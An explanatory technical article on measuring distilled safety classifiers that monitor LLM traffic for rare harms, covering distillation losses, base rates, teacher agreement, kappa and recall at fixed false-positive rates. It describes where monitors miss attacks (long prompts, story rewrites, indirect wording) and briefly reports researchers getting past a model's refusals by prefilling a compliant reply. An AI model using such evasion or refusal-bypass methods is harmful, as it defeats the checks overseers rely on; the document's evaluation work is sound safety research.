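# Measuring distilled safety classifiers on rare harms: recall, calibration and thresholds

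## What a distilled safety classifier is and why rare harms are hard to measure

A distilled safety classifier is a small, cheap model trained to reproduce the harm judgements of a larger one. The larger model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use these classifiers to check messages between users and the model and flag the few that are dangerous, such as a request for weapon instructions. A "monitor" is any classifier that checks traffic for harm, distilled or not.

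Building a student is fairly routine, but testing whether it works is much harder because dangerous messages make up a tiny share of the traffic and some of the teacher's labels are wrong.

### The cost of checking everything

An operator could have a capable LLM check every message. According to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, this could double the cost of the service if the checking model is as capable as the one it checks. Lighter systems are still expensive. The one Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

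The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little computation screens all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test of a cascade on live Claude traffic, during which it was not allowed to block anything. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and computing costs were roughly 40 times lower than for a single large classifier run on every exchange. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. However, harmful messages that the first stage fails to flag never reach the second.

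### From teacher to student

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), gave the method its name and usual form. To distill a safety classifier, the operator runs the teacher on a large set of messages, stores each output as a label, and trains the student to give the same outputs.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, document every step. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, which means a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. It labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in roughly eight hours. The team then trained students of between about 4 million and 500 million parameters on those labels. For testing they kept 6,361 prompts that the teacher never labelled. Labels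 of that sort, made independently of the teacher and treated as the truth, are gold labels. Without them, a test can only show how closely the student copies the teacher, errors included.

The teacher's output can take two forms. A hard label is just the class, harmful or harmless. A soft label is the teacher's probability that the message is harmful, which holds more information. If two messages are both classed as harmless, one at 0.02 and the other at 0.45, only the soft label shows that the second is close to the threshold. This advantage shrinks when the teacher is very confident, because one in a thousand and one in a million are both so near zero that the difference barely changes the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by a temperature *T* above 1, which moves the probabilities towards the middle. The student trains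 at the same temperature and returns to *T* = 1 afterwards. Where correct labels also exist, a second loss term trains the student to match them. The soft-label term must then be multiplied by *T*², because its gradients shrink as 1/*T*².

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, gave an early example for safety classifiers. Write *p* for the teacher's probability that example *i* is harmful, *q* for the student's, and *c* for the dataset's own label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The student minimises

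$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)\;-\;\lambda\big(c_i\log q_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\big)\Big]$$

where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)=p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+(1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}.$$

The first term is zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's and increases as the two probabilities diverge. The second term penalises the student for disagreeing with the dataset's label. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5.

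Their larger problem was a shortage of varied harmful examples. They had another LLM write 100,000 harmful instructions, getting past its refusals by supplying the first words of a compliant reply. Other models wrote responses, and the teacher, again Llama Guard 3, labelled each instruction and response pair. The student had 435 million parameters, needed about a quarter of the teacher's compute to run, and scored higher on average across four public benchmarks. Harmful cases are common in those benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the student performs when they are rare.

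Lee and colleagues tried soft labels at several temperatures but got the best results with hard labels, which they used throughout. With hard labels, the first term of the loss becomes an ordinary penalty for failing to match the teacher's verdict. On the synthetic examples, where the dataset label is also the teacher's verdict, the two terms are identical. Cunningham and colleagues saw similar performance whether they trained on a large classifier's soft labels or on hard labels from their data pipeline.

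An experiment by Hinton and colleagues bears more directly on rare harms. They distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits but removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising one number, the student's bias for the class "3", reduced those errors to 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

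Something similar may explain a result from da Cruz Filho and colleagues. Their training normally gives extra weight to the scarce harmful categories. When they removed this weighting for one small student, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. They kept the cut-off at 0.5 throughout, so these results don't show whether the student had learned less or its scores had all become lower.

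### Text classifiers, probes and prompted models

A distilled text classifier takes the text of a message as input, while an activation probe uses the internal states of the model it monitors. The model has already computed those states, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small text classifier. A prompted LLM needs no training for the task because it is given a written policy along with each message, so the operator can change the policy quickly. A trained classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its own policy-reading models.

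These categories overlap. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a distilled probe, using only labels made by an LLM. On long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and a prompted LLM caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. But on isolated requests, all three prompted LLMs in the test did better than the probe when false alarms had to be few.

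Kramár and colleagues found the same unevenness. A simple probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. A better-designed probe missed only 3% of those attacks, but it missed 42% of attacks that an LLM had rewritten as stories, twice the share that Flash missed.

It is unclear how much of this comes from access to the model's internals. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on a model's original computations and others on replays with altered wording or formatting. Monitors trained on the originals consistently outperformed those trained on the best replay, but by at most 0.014 in AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one). These monitors targeted sycophancy and obedience to planted instructions, not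 harmful requests. Training data and design may account for much of the difference between probes and text classifiers. Either way, a probe's recall is not an estimate of a distilled text classifier's recall, although the arithmetic of rare events is the same for every monitor.

### Ten million messages a day

If a service handles 10 million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, the base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, is 0.001%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. The harms in the example are therefore ten times rarer than possible signs of psychosis or mania.

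The monitor gives each message a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose that at the chosen threshold it catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages and flags one harmless message in a thousand. The four possible outcomes form a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 (false positives) | about 9,989,900 (true negatives) | 9,999,900 |

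Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of about 10,080, or 0.8%. A reviewer would read about 126 flagged messages for each harmful one.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless here. This monitor is 99.9% accurate, but a monitor that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate, because it would get only the 100 harmful messages wrong.

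Lowering the threshold raises recall and the FPR together. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, which averages over many thresholds that no operator of this service could use. Recall and FPR each concern one class only, so the mix of harmful and harmless messages does not enter into them. It does enter into precision. With base rate π, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*,

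$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct, uses this formula to guard against the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector's alarms without considering how common the thing it detects is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is, although its ROC curve is the same in both cases.

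The formula also matches measured precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for a detector from outside AI safety whose precision averaged 95.5% on two pools of data where most cases were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% of cases were positive, its precision was 18.3%, and the formula had predicted 17.7%.

It is easy to make the same mistake with safety benchmarks. The gold set of da Cruz Filho and colleagues contains 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. On this set, the student model with the lowest false-positive rate (3.8%) had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 70.8%. At those rates, the service with 10 million messages would catch about 71 harmful messages a day and raise 383,000 false alarms, a precision of roughly 0.02%. The false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since the team favoured harmless prompts that look like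 violations, but no plausible correction would bring precision back to 99%.

Whether 0.8% precision is too low depends on what happens to a flagged message. If a larger model rechecks the 10,080 flagged messages, it adds little compute, because they are only about 0.1% of the day's traffic. If every flagged message is blocked, 10,000 messages are wrongly blocked each day. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.0008%, or 80 false alarms a day.

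### Scarce cases, doubtful labels and a distant threshold

A random sample of 100,000 messages from this service contains one harmful message on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Testers therefore write harmful cases themselves or search for them, and these cases may not resemble the harmful messages that users send. OpenAI deliberately selects hard cases for its mental-health evaluations and warns that the error rates on them do not represent production traffic.

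The labels are also uncertain. The teacher model used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled about 240 prompts as safe, though they came from two collections that consist entirely of harmful requests. Human experts also disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. When harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. If a labeller went through the whole day's traffic and wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless messages as harmful, the messages marked harmful would include 10,000 mistakes and at most 100 real cases.

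The threshold is also hard to set. An FPR of 0.1% puts it above 99.9% of all harmless scores, so its position depends on the few harmless messages that score highest. On average, fewer than one of 600 harmless test prompts would score above it. Even a few thousand prompts are too few to measure the rate precisely. Alfano and colleagues ran their monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and at the strictest setting none of the three prompted LLMs flagged any. The 95% confidence interval for a result of zero still extends to 0.12%. On 10 million messages a day, that rate would mean 12,000 false alarms.

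## Agreement with the teacher and what it leaves out

Reliable labels for rare harms are scarce, but teacher verdicts are plentiful, so an operator can run the teacher and student on the same sample of traffic and count how often their verdicts match. This figure, called teacher agreement, measures how well the student copies the teacher, not how much harm it catches. When harm is rare, a student can have very high agreement while catching almost none of it.

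### Three measures of agreement

*T* = 1 means the teacher flags a message, *S* = 1 means the student flags it, and *Y* = 1 means the message is truly harmful. Overall agreement is P(*S* = *T*), the share of all messages on which the verdicts match. Agreement on the teacher's positives is P(*S* = 1 | *T* = 1), the share of the teacher's flags that the student repeats. Researchers who treat teacher labels as the truth will report this second figure as "recall", so readers need to know where the labels came from.

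Both measures use verdicts only. A third compares the probabilities, by averaging over all messages the same divergence that appears in the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i).$$

If the teacher scores a message 0.9 and the student scores it 0.6, their verdicts match at a threshold of 0.5, but the divergence is above zero.

*Y* appears in none of these. Accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate compare *S* with *Y*, and so they need gold labels.

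On the service with 10 million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, a teacher with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1% flags 90 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones. A student that never flags anything differs from this teacher on about 10,090 messages, so its overall agreement is 99.9%. Its agreement on the teacher's positives is zero, so measuring that would at least reveal the failure.

The average divergence is no more reliable. Suppose a student gives a probability of 1% to each of the 90 harmful messages that the teacher puts at 99%, and matches the teacher everywhere else. Its average divergence is about 0.00004. A second student gets all 90 right but gives ordinary harmless messages 0.2% where the teacher gives them 0.1%. That changes no verdict, but its average divergence is about 0.0003, more than seven times as high, so it ranks below the student that misses all 90 harmful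 messages.

A common repair for overall agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own flagging rates but judged independently. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), an LLM judge matched human safety labels on 91.9% of cases in one dataset and 93.0% in another, but kappa was 0.838 for the first and 0.766 for the second. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50% in the first dataset and 70% in the second. The student that never flags has a kappa of zero.

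Kappa corrects for how often each model flags. It can't correct for what they flag.

### Harms the teacher catches and harms it misses

Every harmful message is either one the teacher catches or one it misses. The student's true recall is therefore a sum of two parts:

$$R_S=R_T\,a+(1-R_T)\,b,$$

where *R_T* is the teacher's recall, *a* is the share of the teacher's catches that the student also catches, and *b* is the share of the teacher's misses that the student catches.

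A perfect copy has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its recall equals the teacher's, here 90%. An imperfect copy can have higher recall. If the student catches 87 of the 90 harmful messages that the teacher flags and 6 of the 10 that the teacher misses, its recall is 93%. The two models disagree on nine harmful messages, and the student is right on six of them.

A higher *b* lowers the student's agreement with the teacher, because the ten harms that the teacher misses are among the 9,989,910 messages it passes, and each one that the student flags counts as a disagreement. As the student approaches perfect agreement, *b* falls towards zero. Collecting more teacher labels will not show how large *b* is, because the teacher gives those ten messages the same label as the harmless ones.

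It is tempting to read agreement on the teacher's positives as an estimate of *a*. But the teacher's positives include its false alarms, so what the tester actually measures is

$$P(S=1\mid T=1)=\rho\,a+(1-\rho)\,c,$$

where ρ is the teacher's precision and *c* is the share of its false alarms that the student repeats. In the example ρ is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. The harmful messages contribute 0.9% of the figure and the false alarms contribute the rest.

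### A student that copies only the false alarms

Suppose the student repeats all 10,000 of the teacher's false alarms but misses all 100 harmful messages, including the 90 that the teacher flags. Its recall is zero, but it still flags 99.1% of the messages that the teacher flags. Overall agreement is 99.999%, and kappa is 0.996.

A real student is unlikely to fail in such a clear-cut way, because whatever makes a harmless message look dangerous to the teacher is usually present in dangerous messages too. Milder failures are more plausible and can still mislead someone choosing between two students. Suppose one student repeats 95% of the teacher's false alarms and catches half of the 90 harmful messages, while another repeats 94% of the false alarms and catches all 90. Agreement on the teacher's positives is 94.6% for the first and 94.1% for the second. An operator who chooses the first student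 for its higher agreement will miss 45 harmful messages a day that the second would have caught.

High agreement can still guarantee something. The student cannot have dropped more harmful messages than the total number of teacher positives it dropped. If *A* is agreement on the teacher's positives, then

$$a\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-A}{\rho}.$$

To guarantee that the student keeps 90% of the teacher's catches, *A* must reach 99.91%, which means the student can drop at most nine of the teacher's 10,090 flags. If half of the teacher's flags were correct, 95% agreement would give the same guarantee. Benchmarks contain many harmful cases, so the teacher's precision on them is high. This is one reason agreement looks so much more informative on a benchmark than on live traffic.

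The most detailed evidence on how far real students copy their teachers' mistakes comes from particle physics, where classifiers also have to work at very low false-positive rates. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five kinds of student to identify sprays of particles that came from a top quark. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background case, students distilled from the teacher that accepted it were more likely to accept it too.

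Distillation still helped overall, removing many more false positives than it added. The gain came from background cases that the teacher correctly rejected, on which distilled students made far fewer mistakes than undistilled ones. The exception was the tenth of true signals on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher mistook about half of these for background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these signals, and distillation made students more likely to repeat its mistakes, which corresponds to a lower *b* in the terms used above. The physics students also trained on correct labels for every example. A safety student trained only on the teacher's labels doesn't have those correct labels to offset the teacher's mistakes, so it may well inherit more of them.

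Models can share mistakes even when neither was distilled from the other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two low-cost, classifier-like models with LLM judges on human-rated material. On criteria with graded levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Where one of the classifier-like models was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Unstated conventions among the human raters could explain some of this. Even so, a tester who uses a second LLM to check the teacher's labels should not count its agreement as independent confirmation.

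### Fidelity and generalisation

Researchers working on distillation have long distinguished copying well from classifying well. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used "fidelity" for how closely a student matches its teacher and "generalisation" for how well it predicts the correct labels of new data. They measured fidelity by overall agreement and average divergence.

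In one experiment, researchers distilled an image classifier into a network of identical design, which had enough capacity to copy its teacher perfectly but did not. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than the teacher on the test set. As the researchers added more generated images to the data, the student's fidelity to the teacher improved, but its accuracy fell and it lost that advantage. A perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as the teacher, so a student can be more accurate only if it differs from the teacher on some inputs.

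When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than a single one, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Copying helps when the teacher is clearly better than what the student would learn by itself. Even with the ensemble, a considerable gap in fidelity remained, and the team also found low fidelity in a text task, classifying film reviews.

Stanton and colleagues also warned against treating agreement as evidence that a student has learned anything from its teacher. If three models are trained independently and have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, which are the 55% that the first gets right and the 5% that the third gets wrong. The second and third must agree on at least 70%. Neither of the first two was distilled from the third, and the second agrees with it more only because it is more accurate.

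To address this, they distilled a control student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how well it agreed with the original teacher. If the control agrees about as well as the real student, the agreement comes from the student and teacher both getting the easy cases right. The same control would be useful for safety classifiers, because nearly every message is harmless and easy to classify, so any two competent monitors will agree on it.

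Later results are more favorable to fidelity. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on fractions of their teachers' training data and compared each student with a matching model trained on the ordinary labels. The students that gained most in agreement over their matching models also tended to gain most in performance, although none reached perfect agreement. The team presents this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, and it is a fair reason to care about agreement when training a student on limited data. The experiments don't show how useful agreement is as a test for rare harms, because they measured performance over whole test sets and not on a tiny class that matters more than the rest.

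### When the teacher's verdict varies

An LLM teacher may give different verdicts on the same message in different runs. This can happen even at a sampling temperature of zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's output. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used that setting to run five LLM judges three times each on identical prompts asking whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed, depending on the judge. More capable models also vary, and the rate for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge tested, was 6.3%. The team deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary traffic should produce less variation. Outside safety, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of 70 prompts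 over five runs.

This variation puts a ceiling on a student's agreement with the teacher. Let *f* be the probability that the teacher flags a given message on any one run. Two runs of the teacher agree with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)². A student that always gives the same verdict on that message does best by giving the teacher's more frequent verdict, which matches a single run with probability max(*f*, 1 − *f*). If the teacher flags a message in eight runs out of ten, two runs agree 68% of the time and the best student agrees with a run 80% of the time. The ceiling is the average of max(*f*, 1 − *f*) over all messages. It is below 100% if the teacher's verdict varies on any message, but a good student can still agree with the teacher more often than two runs of the teacher agree with each other.

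*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a student's agreement with its teacher to the teacher's agreement with itself. The student imitates LLM traders in a simulated market. The researchers reran the teacher 20 times on each of 1,998 decisions to buy or sell. A fresh run reproduced the recorded decision with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.937. The student reached 0.910, or 97.1% of the teacher's level. When the teacher had to write a new market analysis before each decision, its level fell to 0.786. The student scored 0.725 on this harder test, which looks poor on its own but is 92.3% of the teacher's level. This ratio makes a bad student look better when the teacher is unreliable. A student that always gave the same answer would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on both tests, which is 53.4% of the teacher's level on the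 easier test and 63.6% on the harder one.

For a safety classifier, disagreement between runs of the teacher is concentrated in the flagged messages. Suppose 20,000 of the service's 10 million daily messages are harmless but borderline, and the teacher flags each of them with probability one half. Two runs then disagree on about 10,000 messages, only 0.1% of the total. But the second run repeats only about half of the flags from the first, and no student can predict which half. A student could flag all 20,000, which would bring its agreement on the teacher's positives close to 100% but double the number of false alarms. Agreement on positives should therefore be reported with the number of messages the student flags.

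The wording of the teacher's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote the safety policy without changing its meaning, as three human annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions to the front changed as many as 9.1% of one judge's verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. Rewording added nothing to that variation for GPT-5.6-sol. If an operator rewords the teacher's prompt between labelling the training data and labelling the test data, agreement may drop even though the student has not changed.

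Running the teacher several times and taking the majority verdict makes its labels more consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. That study used two older, small OpenAI models to choose between closely matched answers, which is close to the worst case for stability. Voting does not correct mistakes that the teacher makes on every run.

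### Students that outperform their teachers

A student can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 almost identical harmful requests, and the teacher labels a random 100 of them as harmless. The student can't distinguish those 100 from the others, so the best it can do is give all 1,000 a score near 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of them. Its recall on these requests is 100%, compared with the teacher's 90%, and all 100 disagreements are the teacher's errors.

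Suppose the 100 missed requests are in a language the teacher handles badly. The student can learn to recognise the language and will then let those requests through, as the teacher did, because training averages out errors that look random but preserves those that follow a pattern.

This kind of averaging is poorly suited to rare harms, because few of them have hundreds of near-duplicates in the training data. A high threshold can also undo the benefit. At a threshold of 0.95, the student with scores near 0.9 would let all 1,000 requests through.

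Some students have outperformed their teachers in measured tests, though so far with help from correct labels. In *LLMAAA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label 500 examples for tasks such as finding names in text, then trained small models on them. The small models averaged 79.2 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, while ChatGPT averaged 75.3. The method also used 100 correctly labelled examples, partly to learn how much weight to give each doubtful label, and it selected the examples on which the small model was least sure. When the team selected examples at random, student and teacher tied at 75.3. In the physics experiments, all five students distilled from the weakest teacher outperformed it, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute partly to the correct labels in their training.

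A student can score higher than its teacher on accuracy and still fail to detect the rare class reliably. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a small model trained to classify the urgency of news articles, which scored 72.4% where its teacher scored 67.7%. Always answering "evergreen", the most common class, would have scored about 74%, and the student gave that answer for most articles. None of the models reliably detected breaking news, the rare class, which had six examples. Readers who see that a student beats its teacher on accuracy should first check its result on the rare class.

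Because either model may be wrong, some developers treat disagreement as a reason to doubt the label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models whose developers split the training data in two and used models trained on one half to relabel the other. When a strict and a loose version of the model disagreed on an example, the developers labelled it "controversial" rather than safe or unsafe. Statistical methods can also correct an estimate of recall for faulty labels, but they need some gold labels.

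### Llama Guard 3 and its students on gold labels

The distillation study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues is the clearest published example of testing safety students properly, because the teacher never labelled the gold set. The harmful prompts came from collections of only harmful requests, and the 600 harmless ones from sources that label them safe. The team scored the teacher and its students on the same prompts, counting a prompt as blocked if a model flagged it under any of seven harm categories.

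| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts flagged (of 5,761) | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged (of 600) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.5 billion | 4,078 | 70.8% | 23 | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 4,241 | 73.6% | 29 | 4.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 4,442 | 77.1% | 62 | 10.3% |

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not publish how often the students agreed with the teacher on these prompts, but the totals limit the possible values of *a* and *b*. DistilBERT flagged 201 more harmful prompts than the teacher, so it must have caught at least 201 of the 1,520 that the teacher missed, which puts *b* at 13% or more. For the Qwen student, *a* can be no higher than 96%, because it flagged only 4,078 harmful prompts and the teacher flagged 4,241. DistilBERT's recall at a fixed threshold was higher than the teacher's, although the team describes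 the teacher as a ceiling for its students.

DistilBERT may not be the better classifier, since it also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. With every threshold at 0.5, the three models have different FPRs, and lowering the teacher's threshold would have raised its recall too. On the service with 10 million messages a day, DistilBERT would catch three or four more harmful messages than the teacher but, at the measured rates, raise 550,000 more false alarms. The increase in false alarms would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, but comparing the models' recall is still not very informative until all three have the same FPR.

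The study concludes that the Qwen student has a lower FPR than its teacher, but the evidence does not establish this. The student flagged six fewer of the 600 harmless prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (2.3% to 5.3% for the student, 3.2% to 6.5% for the teacher). The student's advantage is established only against a smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which flagged 11.5% of the prompts. The test set is also too small to establish a very low FPR. A model that flagged none of the 600 prompts could still have an FPR of 0.6%, which would produce 60,000 false alarms a day on 10 million harmless prompts.

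Class weighting had by far the largest effect of the training choices the team tested. About 68% of the training prompts were labeled "safe", and the rarest harm category, self-harm, had roughly 1,300 examples. To compensate, the team multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. Without these weights, the small test model's recall fell by nearly half, as described earlier, and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. The experiment used one random seed and one of the smallest architectures, but an effect this large is unlikely to be noise.

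Unweighted training and overall agreement both count every teacher label equally. A student that passed every prompt would match about two-thirds of the labels. Choosing between training recipes by overall agreement would therefore tend to favour the unweighted one, whose student caught only 26% of harmful prompts.

Correcting the teacher's known mistakes mattered much less. The team added a missing label to 1,711 examples containing personal information and repaired or dropped about 240 prompts that the teacher had wrongly passed. Undoing these corrections changed recall by less than one percentage point, but the corrections affected under 3% of the training data and covered only mistakes the team could identify from a prompt's source. The team could not check prompts from mixed sources this way.

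The teacher and students share some blind spots. Every model in the study found only about 14% of the harmful advice cases and passed most of the rest as safe. Each miss that a student shared with the teacher would count as agreement. The team attributes the failure to the definition of the category, because the 8-billion-parameter teacher did as badly as a student with 4 million parameters.

### Where agreement is useful

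Agreement is still useful, and measuring it takes little time or hardware. A single graphics card with 8 GB of memory labelled that study's whole training set overnight, whereas collecting as many human judgements would be a large project. Agreement can also be measured on live traffic, including new topics and languages for which nobody has written test cases. If the teacher labels a random sample of all messages, the sample will include some that the student passed, which would be missed by checking only the messages it flagged.

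Agreement with the teacher is most useful for catching regressions. When engineers retrain a student, compress it or change the software it runs on, they can run the old and new versions on the same messages and compare both with the same stored teacher labels. The teacher's errors are the same in both comparisons, so a sudden drop in agreement means that the student has changed. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues saw such a change when they compressed their Qwen student to 8-bit numbers. Its average F1 across harm categories fell from 0.503 to 0.467 on their main test set. An agreement check could catch a shift like that within hours and without gold labels, but engineers would need gold labels to tell whether the student had become worse.

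The disagreements themselves are also worth reading. When two models give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong, and the difference in recall between student and teacher depends only on such cases:

$$R_S-R_T=(1-R_T)\,b-R_T\,(1-a).$$

The first term counts harms that only the student catches, and the second counts harms that only the teacher catches. Reviewers can therefore find out which model has the higher recall on that traffic by labelling only the disagreements. For the student that copied only the false alarms, the list of disagreements would consist of 90 harmful messages, and a reviewer would see the problem within minutes, despite an overall agreement of 99.999%. A real list would be longer and contain mostly harmless messages, but it would still be far shorter than the day's traffic. Reviewers could not calculate either model's recall from it, because it leaves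 out harms that both models miss.

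## Recall on the harmful cases that matter

Gold labels make it possible to measure recall, but the result depends on which harmful cases are chosen, sometimes more than on the monitor. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested Llama Guard 3, the teacher in both of the safety distillation projects described earlier. At the same threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when they asked for the same help indirectly.

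Recall therefore depends on the monitor, the threshold and the set of cases. Replacing hard cases with easy ones raises it, as does lowering the threshold. WildGuard, another guard model in Karne's test, flagged about a third of the indirect requests from one public benchmark and more than 60% of those from each of two others. "Tail recall" means recall on a stated set of rare or severe harms at a stated false-positive rate, which fixes both the cases and the threshold in advance.

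### Why a higher AUROC can mean lower recall

Because AUROC needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but risky to rely on when false alarms must be rare. For example, two monitors might run on the service with 10 million messages a day, 100 of them harmful. Monitor A scores 10 of the harmful messages above every harmless one, and the other 90 just below the top 2% of harmless messages. Monitor B scores 70 of the harmful messages above every harmless one, but its scores for the other 30 are no better than random.

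The AUROC is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.982 for A and 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85 for B. But at an FPR of 0.1%, A catches 10 harmful messages and B catches 70. A catches more than B only when the FPR reaches 2%, which means 200,000 false alarms a day.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.982 | 0.850 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 10% | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
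| Area under precision-recall curve, half of cases harmful | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Area under precision-recall curve, 100 harmful in 10 million | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 10% | 70% |

Partial AUROC counts only the left-hand end of the ROC curve, up to some limit α on the FPR. Dividing by α turns it into the average recall over that range:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}R(F)\,dF.$$

*Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026) uses a limit of 10% to focus the comparison on the highest-scoring candidates. That may suit drug screening, but here it would allow a million false alarms a day, and A would still rank first. B ranks ahead of A only when the limit is below about 6%.

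The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Because precision depends on the base rate, so does the area under this curve. A again has the larger area on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, but B has the larger area at the service's real base rate. Like AUROC, however, this area averages over many thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a medical-imaging study, warns that neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve alone shows how many false alarms to expect.

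Recall at a fixed FPR is the figure the operator needs. But which of two monitors has higher recall can change at a slightly different FPR, so it makes sense to report recall at several, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

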